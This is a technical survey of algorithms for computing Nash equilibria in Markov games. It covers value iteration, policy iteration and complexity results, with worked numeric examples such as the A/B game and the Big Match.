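# Algorithms for computing Nash equilibria in Markov games

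## Markov games, Nash equilibria and ways of accessing a game

A Markov game, which game theorists usually call a stochastic game, models several players who act repeatedly in a situation that their actions change. At each step, the players see the current state, choose their actions simultaneously, collect rewards and move to a new state that depends partly on chance. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, had in mind firms that compete for the same market in every period and whose current actions influence which game they play next. The model is now also the usual starting point for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment.

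A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Every finite discounted Markov game has one. How hard it is to find depends on how the players' rewards are related, what the algorithm can learn about the game, and how strong an equilibrium is needed.

### The model and its two simplest cases

Barakat (2025), in *Introduction to Stochastic Games and Multi-Agent RL*, lists the parts of a finite Markov game:

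- N players and a finite set S of states;
- for each player i, a finite set Aᵢ of actions (one action from every player makes up a joint action a);
- for each player i, a reward rᵢ(s, a) for the joint action a in state s;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′;
- a starting distribution ρ over the states;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward with every step of delay.

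The number of joint actions is the product of the players' action counts, so writing down a game can take space exponential in the number of players. For example, ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is 1/(1−γ). This number is called the effective horizon and is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. But the first ten steps contribute only about 65% of the total, and it takes 66 steps to bring the remainder below 0.01. Other work uses a finite horizon, where play stops after H steps and the rewards are added without discounting.

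A Markov game with only one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker in a changing environment. A Markov game with only one state and γ set to zero, so that only the immediate reward counts, is a one-shot game. If a one-shot game has two players and one's gain is the other's loss, a single matrix describes it. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and the entry where they meet is player 1's gain.

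*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through an example small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, two players with two actions each, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In state 0 the players play matching pennies, where player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In state 1 the payoff matrix has rows (0, 3) and (2, −1). After each round the game moves to the other state, whatever the players do.

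### Policies, values and the Nash gap

A stationary policy sets action probabilities from the current state alone. A time-dependent policy may also use the step number, and a history-dependent one may use everything that has happened so far. With a finite horizon, time-dependent policies are the natural choice, because a player with one step left has no later rewards to consider and may want to act differently than it would earlier in the same state.

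The value of a joint policy π to player i is the expected discounted sum of that player's rewards from state s:

Vᵢ(s, π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

For stationary policies, the values can be found by solving one linear equation per state instead of summing the infinite series. Each equation sets the value of a state equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Suppose that in the two-state example player 1 picks the first row with probability 0.8 in both states, and player 2 picks the first column with probability 0.25. Player 1's expected reward is then −0.3 per visit to state 0 and 1.75 per visit to state 1. Solving V(0) = −0.3 + 0.9 V(1) and V(1) = 1.75 + 0.9 V(0) gives V(0) ≈ 6.71 and V(1) ≈ 7.79.

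A best response is a policy that maximises one player's value while the others' policies stay fixed. If the others play stationary policies, they are part of the environment, and the player faces a Markov decision process. In *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, Neyman proves David Blackwell's classical result that every finite discounted Markov decision process has a single deterministic stationary policy that does at least as well as any other strategy from every starting state. So stationary policies form an equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to another stationary policy, and deviations that depend on the history need not be checked.

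In the example, both players can do much better by changing policy. Player 1's best response is the second row in state 0 and the first row in state 1, which raises the value from state 0 to 13.29, a gain of 6.58. Player 2's best response is the second column in state 0 and the first column in state 1, which lowers player 1's value to −1.26, a gain of 7.97 for player 2. The Nash gap from state 0 is therefore 7.97 if it is defined as the largest gain and 14.55 if it is defined as the sum. Both conventions are common. The score of 6.71 alone doesn't determine either gap. Garrido-Merchán concludes that the score of two policies against each other is a property of the pair, and that judging one of them alone requires solving for a best response to it.

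An ε-Nash equilibrium is a joint policy whose largest gain is at most ε. In symbols, for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

Vᵢ(ρ, π) ≥ Vᵢ(ρ, (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)) − ε,

where π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies and Vᵢ(ρ, π) averages the value over the starting distribution. The size of ε means little without the scale of the values. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, multiply every value by 1−γ, which keeps it within the range of the rewards. An error of 0.01 on their scale is an error of 0.1 on the unscaled one when γ = 0.9, and of 10 when γ = 0.999.

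This report often refers to coarse correlated equilibria, a weaker notion than Nash equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players may coordinate through a shared random signal, and no player gains by committing to a different policy before seeing the signal. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players don't use the signal.

### Equilibrium from one start and equilibrium everywhere

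The inequality above averages over the starting distribution, so it does not require players to act optimally in states that play never reaches. In a two-step game, for example, player 1 may stop at once, for rewards of 1 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, or enter. After entry, player 2 chooses between fighting, which gives both players 0, and sharing, which gives player 1 a reward of 2 and player 2 a reward of 1. Suppose player 2 plans to fight and player 1 stops. Neither can gain from the starting state by changing strategy alone, since player 1 would get 0 by entering and player 2's plan does not affect the rewards while player 1 stops. This equilibrium depends on player 2's threat to fight, even though player 2 would do better to share if player 1 entered.

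Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, defined the two requirements separately, one for the game that starts at a given state and the other for the whole game, where the inequality must hold at every state. Economists call a stationary equilibrium of the stronger kind a Markov perfect equilibrium. With γ = 0.9, the two-step game has only one, in which player 2 shares and player 1 enters. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, call the same distinction "perfect" versus "non-perfect".

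If the starting distribution ρ gives every state positive probability, a stationary policy profile that is an exact equilibrium on average over ρ is also an equilibrium from every state. Each player has a best response that is optimal from all states at once, so the gain from switching to it is never negative, and the average gain is zero only if the gain is zero at every state. For approximate equilibria the guarantee is weaker, because an average gain of ε allows a gain of up to ε/ρ(s) at state s. With a uniform start over 1,000 states, an average gain of 0.001 allows a gain of 1 at a single state.

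### Why an equilibrium exists, and why that does not find it

In separate 1964 papers, Fink and Takahashi proved that every discounted Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary Nash equilibrium that holds at every state. Takahashi also allowed infinite action sets and, instead of a discount factor, used a positive probability that the game stops at each step. This has the same effect as discounting, since γ can be interpreted as the probability that play continues.

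Fink's proof first fixes a stationary joint policy x and computes the value of each player's best response to it. The one-step optimisation used to compute these values is a contraction, meaning that it reduces the distance between any two guesses of the values to at most γ times what it was. Repeating it therefore converges to the same values from any starting guess. The proof then maps x to a set of replies, which are the joint policies in which every player uses, in every state, only actions that are optimal against x given those values. Fink verifies the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which implies that some x belongs to its own set of replies and is therefore an equilibrium.

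The contraction stage is an algorithm, but the Kakutani stage is not, because Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists without giving a procedure for finding it. The obvious procedure, having the players take turns best-responding to each other, can cycle. In matching pennies, suppose both players start on heads. Player 2, who wants a mismatch, switches to tails, and player 1 follows. Player 2 then switches back to heads, and player 1 follows again, which returns them to the start. They never reach the equilibrium, in which both choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

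Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, give a smoother version of the proof, modelled on John Nash's own for one-shot games. Let gᵢ(s, a) be what player i would gain in state s by taking action a once and then returning to the current policy, or zero if that is a loss. Their map replaces the probability πᵢ(a | s) by

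[πᵢ(a | s) + gᵢ(s, a)] / [1 + sum of gᵢ(s, b) over all actions b].

Probability thus moves towards actions that do better than the current policy, and the map leaves π unchanged exactly when π is an equilibrium. Because the map is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some policy unchanged. Continuity is a far weaker property than contraction, which requires a bound below 1 on how much the map can stretch distances. Deng and colleagues prove a bound of 11NS²A²R/(1−γ)², where S and A here count states and actions and R is the largest reward. For two players, two states, two actions, rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 35,200.

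Because an equilibrium exists, searching a fine enough grid of policies will find an approximate one, but this is infeasible even for small games. Two players with two actions in each of ten states have 20 probabilities to set, and a grid with 100 values for each has 10⁴⁰ points.

### Matrix games and linear programming

For zero-sum matrix games there is a much better route. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that, for any payment matrix M,

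max over x of min over y of xᵀMy = min over y of max over x of xᵀMy,

where x and y are the players' probabilities over rows and columns. Player 1 can guarantee a certain expected payment, player 2 can hold player 1 to the same amount, and this amount is the value of the game. Any x that achieves the guarantee forms an equilibrium with any y that does so on the other side. Outside zero-sum games this convenience fails. Two drivers can both keep left or both keep right, and combining half of one equilibrium with half of the other puts them on a collision course.

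Daskalakis (2017), in *The Minimax Theorem*, credits George Dantzig with the proof that matters for computation, which goes through linear programming, the task of maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Player 1 solves:

maximise v
subject to Σᵢ xᵢMᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j,
Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and xᵢ ≥ 0 for every row i.

The strategy x guarantees player 1 a payment of at least v. It is enough to check single columns, since a random choice among columns yields an average of their payments. Player 2 likewise minimises an upper bound on the payment from every row, and the two optimal values are equal by the duality theorem of linear programming. The computation takes time polynomial in the players' numbers of actions, according to Shah's lecture slides.

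In state 1 of the two-state example, let p be the probability of the first row. The constraints are 2 − 2p ≥ v for the first column and 4p − 1 ≥ v for the second. The best choice is p = 1/2, which gives v = 1, and player 2 plays the first column with probability 2/3. Matching pennies, the game in state 0, has value 0. Since actions in this game do not affect the next state, the values of the whole game satisfy V(0) = 0 + 0.9 V(1) and V(1) = 1 + 0.9 V(0), so V(0) ≈ 4.74 and V(1) ≈ 5.26.

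The stage game at a state is the one-shot game whose payoffs are the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. It usually can't be solved on its own, because its payoffs depend on the values of other states, which depend on equilibria that haven't been computed yet. In the zero-sum case, Shapley's algorithm starts with a guess at these values and improves it by solving the stage games repeatedly. This works because solving a matrix game preserves the contraction. No operator with this property is available for general rewards, and Garrido-Merchán concludes that only the existence of equilibria carries over.

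### Classes of games

A zero-sum game has two players whose rewards add up to zero at every state and joint action. In a turn-based game, such as chess, only one player chooses an action at each state, and the game may or may not be zero-sum. In a Markov potential game, one function changes by exactly as much as a player's value whenever that player alone changes policy; the simplest case is when all players receive the same rewards. In a single-controller game, every player can affect the rewards but only one affects the next state. In an adversarial team game, a group with a common reward plays against a single opponent. In a general-sum game, the players' rewards need not be related, so an algorithm for general-sum games also applies to all the other classes.

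### What counts as fast

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, which is the number of digits needed to write the game down. If the power is 2, doubling the input length multiplies the time by about four. The number of deterministic stationary policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. A player with two actions in each of 50 states has 2⁵⁰ such policies, or about a million billion, and adding another state doubles the number.

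A discount factor with few digits can give a long effective horizon. For example, γ = 0.999999 has only six decimals, but its effective horizon is a million steps. An algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ) is therefore fast for moderate γ but not polynomial when γ is part of the input. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have. Some results establish this only when γ is a fixed constant.

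The relevant hardness class for equilibria is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. Its defining problem involves an enormous set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, and a quick rule for looking up a point's neighbours. Given a point where a path begins, the task is to find the end of a path or the beginning of another one. A solution always exists because the path must end somewhere. Following the arrows always works, but if each point has a 100-digit label, the walk may take longer than any computer could manage, and no known method is fast in every case. PPAD consists of the problems that can be quickly translated into this one. A PPAD-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game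 is PPAD-complete, and finding one in a general-sum Markov game is at least as hard, because Markov games include one-shot games as a special case.

Hansen and Nie construct three-player turn-based games whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities, so no algorithm can output it exactly as fractions. Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization*, distinguish two kinds of approximation: a policy from which no player can gain much by deviating, and a policy close to an exact equilibrium. An ε-Nash equilibrium is of the first kind and may be far from any exact equilibrium. The complexity class PPAD typically captures the first kind, while the class FIXP deals with exact fixed points and points close to them.

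### Four kinds of access

Running time fully measures an algorithm's efficiency only if the algorithm knows the game. Garrido-Merchán separates planning, in which the model is known, from learning, in which the algorithm has only samples of play, and warns that a method valid for planning may not be usable for learning. A finer division has four levels.

When the rules of the game are known, the algorithm receives every reward and transition probability. It can evaluate a policy exactly, compute best responses and solve stage games. Its computational complexity is the number of arithmetic operations it performs.

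A simulator, also called a generative model, returns a random next state and a reward for any chosen state and joint action. Efficiency is measured by the number of samples used. The simplest strategy is to sample every pair of state and joint action m times, use the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities and solve the resulting game. Sampling errors shrink in proportion to 1/√m, so halving them takes four times as many samples. Even when few samples are needed, the computation may be slow, because the algorithm still has to find an equilibrium of the estimated game, which can be hard in a general-sum game even with perfect estimates.

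An algorithm that can access the game only by playing it must start where the game starts and reach other states by acting. Its efficiency is measured by the number of steps or episodes (complete runs from a start) it needs. Suppose a corridor has 20 states, and in each state one of two joint actions leads onward while the other leads back to the beginning. Random play reaches the far end in about one attempt in a million, whereas an algorithm with a simulator can sample the far end on its first call. The players' observations may also be limited. In the independent learning that Barakat describes, each player observes only the state and its own action and reward. The algorithm then doesn't have to handle every joint action, so guarantees typically scale with the sum of the players' action counts instead of the product.

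When an algorithm learns by playing the game, a common measure of success is Nash regret, the average over all rounds of the most any player could have gained in that round by changing only their own policy. If this average is at most ε, at least one of the policies played was an ε-Nash equilibrium. Finding that policy is a separate task, and a low average does not guarantee that the last policy was close to an equilibrium.

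With fixed data, the algorithm gets a set of recorded steps and cannot collect more. The amount of data is measured by the number of records, but what they cover matters just as much. If the players who generated the data always followed the same deterministic equilibrium, the records contain the rewards from that equilibrium but not from any deviation, so no algorithm could use them to confirm that it is an equilibrium. Confirming this also requires records of each player deviating while the others keep to their policies.

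Anyone with a stronger form of access to a game can reproduce the weaker forms. Someone who knows the rules can build a simulator, someone with a simulator can play the game from its start, and someone who can play can record data. An algorithm designed for fixed data therefore runs in all four settings, and a proof that a problem is hard with known rules also applies to the other three.

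## Value iteration for zero-sum games with known rules

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games dealt with the two-player zero-sum case. Its method, which computer scientists usually call value iteration, is still the basis of most algorithms for that case. The method works because a zero-sum matrix game has a single value, which a linear program can find quickly. All rewards below are player 1's, so player 1 maximises them and player 2 minimises them.

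### The algorithm

Start with any guess V(s) at the value of each state, for example zero, and repeat three steps:

1. For every state s, write down the stage game, whose entry for actions a and b is r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′), summed over next states s′.
2. Solve each of these matrix games by linear programming.
3. Replace V(s) by the value of the stage game at s, for all states at once.

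One round turns the guess V into a new guess, TV, where T is called Shapley's operator. With 1,000 states and ten actions per player, a round requires filling in 100,000 matrix entries, each an average over up to 1,000 next states, and then solving 1,000 small linear programs.

A game with one state is enough to see the process at work. Both players choose A or B, and γ = 1/2. If both choose A, player 1 receives 1 and the game ends. If both choose B, player 1 receives 1 and they play again. If their choices differ, player 1 receives nothing and the game ends. With a guess of v, the stage game has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1 + v/2). A player 1 who picks A with probability p expects p against A and (1 − p)(1 + v/2) against B. The two are equal at p = (1 + v/2)/(2 + v/2), which is then also the value of the matrix. Each round therefore replaces v by

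(1 + v/2) / (2 + v/2).

Starting from 0, value iteration produces the guesses 0.5, 0.5556, 0.5610 and 0.5615. Their limit v satisfies v² + 3v − 2 = 0, so v = (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.5616. In equilibrium, both players choose A with probability v.

### Why the guesses converge

The proof, which Barakat sketches in his lecture notes, uses the fact that changing every entry of a matrix game by at most d changes its value by at most d. If player 1 keeps the strategy that was optimal for the old matrix, the payoff it guarantees falls by at most d, so the new value is at least the old value minus d. Swapping the two matrices shows that the new value is at most the old value plus d. The argument does not extend to general-sum games, because their stage games can have several equilibria with different payoffs.

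Now take two guesses V and W that differ by at most D in any state. Each entry of a stage game contains γ times an average of the guesses, so the entries differ by at most γD, and therefore the values do too:

max over s of |TV(s) − TW(s)| ≤ γ · max over s of |V(s) − W(s)|.

This makes T a contraction with factor γ. The change from one guess to the next shrinks by at least a factor of γ every round, so the changes add up to a finite total and the guesses converge to some V\* with TV\* = V\*. This V\* is unique, because applying T to two different fixed points would leave the distance between them unchanged, but a contraction must reduce it.

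We still need to show that the players can achieve V\*. Let x\* be player 1's stationary policy that plays optimally in the stage games built from V\*. If player 1 follows x\*, then whatever player 2 does in a state, the expected reward plus γ times the expected V\* of the next state is at least V\* of the current state. Applying this inequality repeatedly over n steps shows that the expected discounted rewards from those steps, plus γⁿ times the expected V\* of the state reached, total at least V\*(s₀). The last term goes to zero as n grows, so x\* guarantees player 1 at least V\*(s₀), even if player 2's choices depend on the whole history. By the same argument with the roles reversed, player 2 has a stationary policy y\* that holds player 1 to at most V\*(s₀). Therefore x\* and y\* form a Nash equilibrium from every state, and the proof does not require Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem.

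Shapley's original model had a chance of stopping at every step instead of a discount factor. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) uses this version. If every step ends the game with probability at least q, the contraction factor is 1 − q.

### How many rounds it takes

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). A first guess of zero is then off by at most 1/(1−γ), and after k rounds the error is at most γᵏ/(1−γ). To bring it down to ε, it is enough that

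k ≥ ln(1/((1−γ)ε)) / ln(1/γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the condition is 0.99ᵏ ≤ 0.0001, and 917 rounds are enough. A game whose reward is 1 at every step, whatever the players do, requires all 917.

At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, each further decimal place of accuracy takes about 229 more rounds. Lengthening the effective horizon by raising γ to 0.999 increases the total much more, from 917 rounds to 11,508.

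Value iteration converges faster than the bound in many games. In the A/B game, the error falls roughly tenfold per round, although the contraction property guarantees only a halving. An error in the guess matters only if play continues, which requires both players to choose B. Near equilibrium this happens with probability 0.19, and multiplying by γ gives about 0.096, the fraction of the error that remains after each round.

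The change in the value estimates during a round bounds their error, which can't be measured directly because V\* is unknown. If no state's value changes by more than η, the new estimates are within γη/(1−γ) of V\*. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.0001 guarantees an error below 0.01, while a change of 0.01 guarantees only that the error is at most 0.99. Similarly, if solving the stage games inexactly adds an error of up to η per round, the accumulated error from this source stays below η/(1−γ).

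### From approximate values to policies

An equilibrium consists of policies, and a policy computed from approximate values may have a larger error than the values themselves. Suppose V is within δ of V\* in every state, and player 1 plays greedily on V, using a policy x that is optimal in the stage games built from V. Let Vˣ be the value of x when player 2 responds optimally, and let g be the largest shortfall V\* − Vˣ over all states.

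Write Tₓ for the update in which player 1 is stuck with x and only player 2 optimises. Tₓ is also a γ-contraction, and its fixed point is Vˣ. Because x is optimal in the stage games for V, TₓV equals TV, and so

V\* − Vˣ = (TV\* − TV) + (TₓV − TₓVˣ).

The first bracket is at most γδ. The second is at most γ(δ + g), since V is within δ of V\* and V\* is within g of Vˣ. Hence g ≤ 2γδ + γg, which rearranges to

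g ≤ 2γδ/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, values accurate to 0.01 thus ensure only that the policy's guaranteed payoff is within 1.98 of the best possible. Getting within 0.01 requires values accurate to about 0.00005, which takes 1,443 rounds instead of 917. If both players play greedily on the same V, their possible gains from deviating sum to at most 4γδ/(1−γ).

The bound can overstate the loss. In the A/B game, the guess after one round is 0.5, which is off by about 0.062, so the formula allows a loss of 0.123. The greedy policy picks A with probability 5/9 and guarantees 0.5556, a loss of 0.006. Policy iteration takes advantage of this by computing the value a greedy policy guarantees and using it as the next guess.

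### Backward induction for a finite horizon

If the game stops after H steps, the same calculation gives the exact answer and nothing has to converge. With no steps left, every state is worth V₀ = 0. With h steps left, V_h(s) is the value of the matrix with entries

r(s, a, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V_{h−1}(s′).

After H rounds, the algorithm has computed the value of the whole game and an optimal policy for every number of remaining steps. The resulting policy generally depends on the time step.

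Discounted value iteration from a guess of zero is backward induction with a discount factor γ. Its kth guess is the value of the game cut off after k steps, so the A/B game is worth 0.5 if the players play only once. Player 1 can therefore avoid the loss from greedy play by storing the policies from all 917 rounds, using them from last to first, and then playing anything. Since rewards are never negative, this guarantees a result within 0.01 of V\*, but it requires memory for 917 policies.

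Backward induction takes few arithmetic operations, but the numbers it computes can need a very large number of digits. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, build small win-or-lose games that multiply balances, where a state's balance is the probability of winning from it minus the probability of losing. From two existing states they construct a third, with two actions per player, whose balance is one eighth of the product of theirs. If each new state uses the previous one as both inputs, the number of binary digits in the balance roughly doubles each time. After 20 such states the balance is 2 to the power −3,145,725. An algorithm that rounds its numbers avoids this growth but no longer gives the exact value.

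### Why an exact solution is a different problem

All the numbers that define the A/B game are simple fractions, but its value contains √17, so no algorithm can print it in full. An algorithm can output an equation that the value satisfies, approximate the value, or decide whether it exceeds a given threshold.

The threshold question is easy when it involves only one square root, because squaring both sides removes the root. When it involves many, it leads to the square-root-sum problem: given positive integers a₁, …, aₙ and k, decide whether √a₁ + … + √aₙ is at least k. The sum may be extremely close to k, and nobody has proved that a reasonable number of digits is always enough to compare them. It has been an open question since the 1970s whether the problem is even in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

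Etessami and Yannakakis show that deciding whether the value of a zero-sum Markov game is at least a given number is at least as hard as the square-root question. For each integer aᵢ, they build a state much like the A/B game. A mismatch ends play with payoff 0, and a match gives a chance of reaching a target with payoff 1. One of the two matching pairs also gives a chance of playing again. They choose the probabilities so that the state has value dᵢ + eᵢ√aᵢ for known fractions dᵢ and eᵢ. A starting state leads to each of these states with probability proportional to 1/eᵢ, which cancels the weights eᵢ. The starting state's value is D + E(√a₁ + … + √aₙ), with D and E known, so comparing it with D + Ek answers the square-root question.

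In the other direction, Etessami and Yannakakis place the exact problem in FIXP, the class of exact fixed-point problems. Shapley's operator does not fit the definition of FIXP directly because it requires solving a linear program, and it is unknown whether additions, multiplications and comparisons can do this in a number of steps polynomial in the program's dimensions. Their proof therefore adds the action probabilities as unknowns and applies Nash's map to the stage game at every state. The fixed points of the combined system are exactly the values together with optimal policies.

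According to Hansen and Nie, the precise complexity of computing optimal stationary policies is still open. Exponential-time algorithms can find exact solutions in symbolic form, and a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the values when the number of states is a fixed constant, as *Approximating the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2018) reports.

For undiscounted games, Asadi and Chatterjee have since strengthened the hardness result. Their multiplying states can simulate any short program that starts from 0 and 1 and adds, subtracts and multiplies. Deciding whether a game has value at least 1/2 is then as hard as deciding whether the program's result is positive, which is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots. Every play in their games ends after a bounded number of steps, so the difficulty already arises in backward induction.

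### Approximation when the discount factor is close to 1

Approximating the values is much easier. For any fixed γ, value iteration approximates them in polynomial time, since the number of rounds grows only with the number of digits wanted. But it is not polynomial when γ is part of the input. For example, with γ = 0.999999 and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 18 million rounds.

It is not known whether some other algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of digits of γ. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that the approximation problem is in PPAD, so it is no harder than finding an equilibrium of a two-player general-sum matrix game. Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues (2024) showed in *Monotone Contractions* that it is also in a smaller class, UEOPL, whose problems each have a unique solution at the end of a single path along which a score keeps improving.

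The proof by Batziou and colleagues relies on Shapley's operator being monotone as well as a contraction. Monotone means that raising the guess in some states never lowers the new guess in any state. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) had used monotonicity alone to reduce the problem to finding a fixed point on a grid. Such a grid can have several fixed points, but UEOPL requires a unique solution, so Batziou and colleagues pick the lowest one. No fast way is known to check that a fixed point is the lowest when the function is only monotone, but the contraction property makes the check fast.

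They also obtain an algorithm whose running time for a game with d states is a polynomial in the size of the game times

(c · log(1/ε))^⌈d/3⌉,

where c is a constant and ⌈d/3⌉ is d/3 rounded up. The best earlier exponent was ⌈d/2⌉ + 1. For three states the time is proportional to the number of digits, which beats 18 million rounds easily. For 30 states the exponent is 10, and value iteration is likely to be the better choice unless γ is extremely close to 1. Batziou and colleagues also mention a method by Chen and others that evaluates a contraction only about d² log(1/ε) times. It may, however, need exponential time to decide where to evaluate next, so it does not settle the question either.

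The newest bounds concern discount factors so close to 1 that writing them out in binary is impractical. Asadi and Chatterjee study γ = 1 − 2^(−2^B), which has 2^B binary digits but can be specified by B alone. The result of Batziou and colleagues does not cover this case. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that approximating the values is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In the previous bound, the checker also needed an oracle that answers NP problems.

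Their certificates use an idea that also works in ordinary games. To prove that player 1 can guarantee at least L, it is enough to supply a policy x and check once that L ≤ TₓL in every state. Because Tₓ is monotone, applying it repeatedly can only raise L, and the sequence converges to Vˣ. In the A/B game, suppose player 1 chooses A with probability 0.56, and take L = 0.56. Player 1 gets 0.56 against A and 0.44 × 1.28 ≈ 0.563 against B, so the check succeeds. A similar check for player 2 succeeds with 0.562, which proves without any square roots that the value lies between 0.56 and 0.562. For extreme discount factors, the hard part was to show that suitable bounds always have a short description. Asadi and Chatterjee write them as sums and differences of a few powers of two, with the exponents in binary.

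A solution that can be checked quickly may still be hard to find. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for these approximation problems remains a major open question, even for turn-based games.

### Without discounting: the Big Match

Extreme discount factors matter because they approximate undiscounted games, where player 1 maximises the long-run average reward. Stationary policies can fail completely in these games. The standard example is the Big Match, which *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) uses to study how much memory good play requires.

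At every step player 2 chooses 0 or 1 and player 1 tries to predict the choice, earning a point if the prediction is right. The first time player 1 predicts 1, the payoff from that step repeats at every later step, whether it was one point or zero. Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every time.

Suppose player 1 uses a stationary policy that predicts 1 with probability p. If p = 0, player 2 always chooses 1 and player 1 is wrong every time. If p is positive, player 2 always chooses 0. Eventually player 1 predicts 1, is wrong, and earns nothing from then on. Player 1's long-run average payoff is zero in both cases.

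With discounting, the game has value 1/2 when rewards are multiplied by 1−γ, and player 1 has an optimal stationary policy that predicts 1 with probability (1−γ)/(2−γ), or about 0.0099 for γ = 0.99. Against an opponent who always chooses 0, player 1 collects a point per step for about 100 steps before predicting 1 and earning nothing from then on. Those steps amount to half of the maximum discounted total but add nothing to the long-run average. As γ approaches 1, the policy approaches "never predict 1", which also guarantees a long-run average of only 0.

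Without discounting, Shapley's equation also loses its unique solution. The stage game then has rows (v, v) and (0, 1), and its value is v for every v between 0 and 1. Every v in that range therefore solves the equation, and value iteration never changes an initial guess between 0 and 1.

Player 1 can still guarantee an average as close to 1/2 as desired, but only by taking into account past play, not just the number of steps. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, showed that every finite zero-sum game without discounting has a value. The number of memory states their near-optimal strategies use grows linearly with the number of steps played, and Hansen and colleagues reduce this to logarithmic growth. Hansen and colleagues also show that in the Big Match no fixed number of memory states is enough if the opponent can see which one player 1 is in.

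In undiscounted games, the value is easier to approximate than the policy. The value is the limit of the discounted values as γ approaches 1, and Asadi and Chatterjee use this limit to extend their TFNP result to long-run averages. Some classes of undiscounted games, including turn-based games, do have near-optimal stationary policies.

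## Policy iteration for zero-sum games with known rules

Value iteration solves every stage game in every round, but it keeps only the values for the next round and discards the policies that achieve them. Raghavan points out in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that this is wasteful. Policy iteration instead computes the values the players would get if they followed those policies forever, and uses these values as the next guess.

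Ronald Howard introduced policy iteration in 1960 for Markov decision processes. His method evaluates the current policy exactly, by solving a system of linear equations with one equation per state, and then switches to the best action in each state given those values. Each new policy is at least as good as the last from every state, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the method stops at an optimal one. In a game, the value of a policy also depends on what the opponent does, and the two classical extensions of Howard's method make different assumptions about how the opponent plays.

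### Hoffman–Karp: evaluate against the best reply

Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp's 1966 scheme assumes that the opponent replies as well as possible. Starting from a guess V, each round has three steps:

1. Solve the stage games built from V and keep player 1's optimal policy x.
2. Fix x and solve the Markov decision process that player 2 then faces. The result is Vˣ, the payoff that x guarantees from each state.
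3. Replace V by Vˣ.

The scheme converges because the guarantees never get worse. Let x be the current policy and x′ the next one. As before, T is Shapley's operator and Tₓ is the same update with player 1 stuck with x. Then

Vˣ = TₓVˣ ≤ TVˣ = Tₓ′Vˣ.

The inequality holds because T maximizes over player 1's policies in the stage games, and x is one of those policies. The last equality holds because x′ attains that maximum. Since Tₓ′ is monotone, applying it repeatedly never lowers the values, which converge to Vˣ′. Hence Vˣ ≤ TVˣ ≤ Vˣ′ ≤ V\*. Vˣ′ is therefore at least as close to V\* as TVˣ, the result of one round of value iteration from Vˣ, so the error shrinks by at least a factor of γ per round.

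Sometimes the error shrinks no faster than in value iteration. In the A/B game from the previous section, player 2's best reply to each new policy is to choose A, which ends the game. Solving player 2's decision process therefore adds nothing, and from a guess of 0 the scheme produces the same guesses as value iteration. With the players' roles exchanged, it produces 0.6667, 0.5714 and 0.5625, which approach the value from above. Running both versions therefore gives lower and upper bounds on the value.

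In turn-based games, a deterministic x is enough, so the scheme stops after finitely many rounds. *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, 2010) bounds the number of rounds for a constant discount factor, but its proof does not cover simultaneous moves. With simultaneous moves, the optimal probabilities can be irrational, and the scheme generally only converges to them in the limit.

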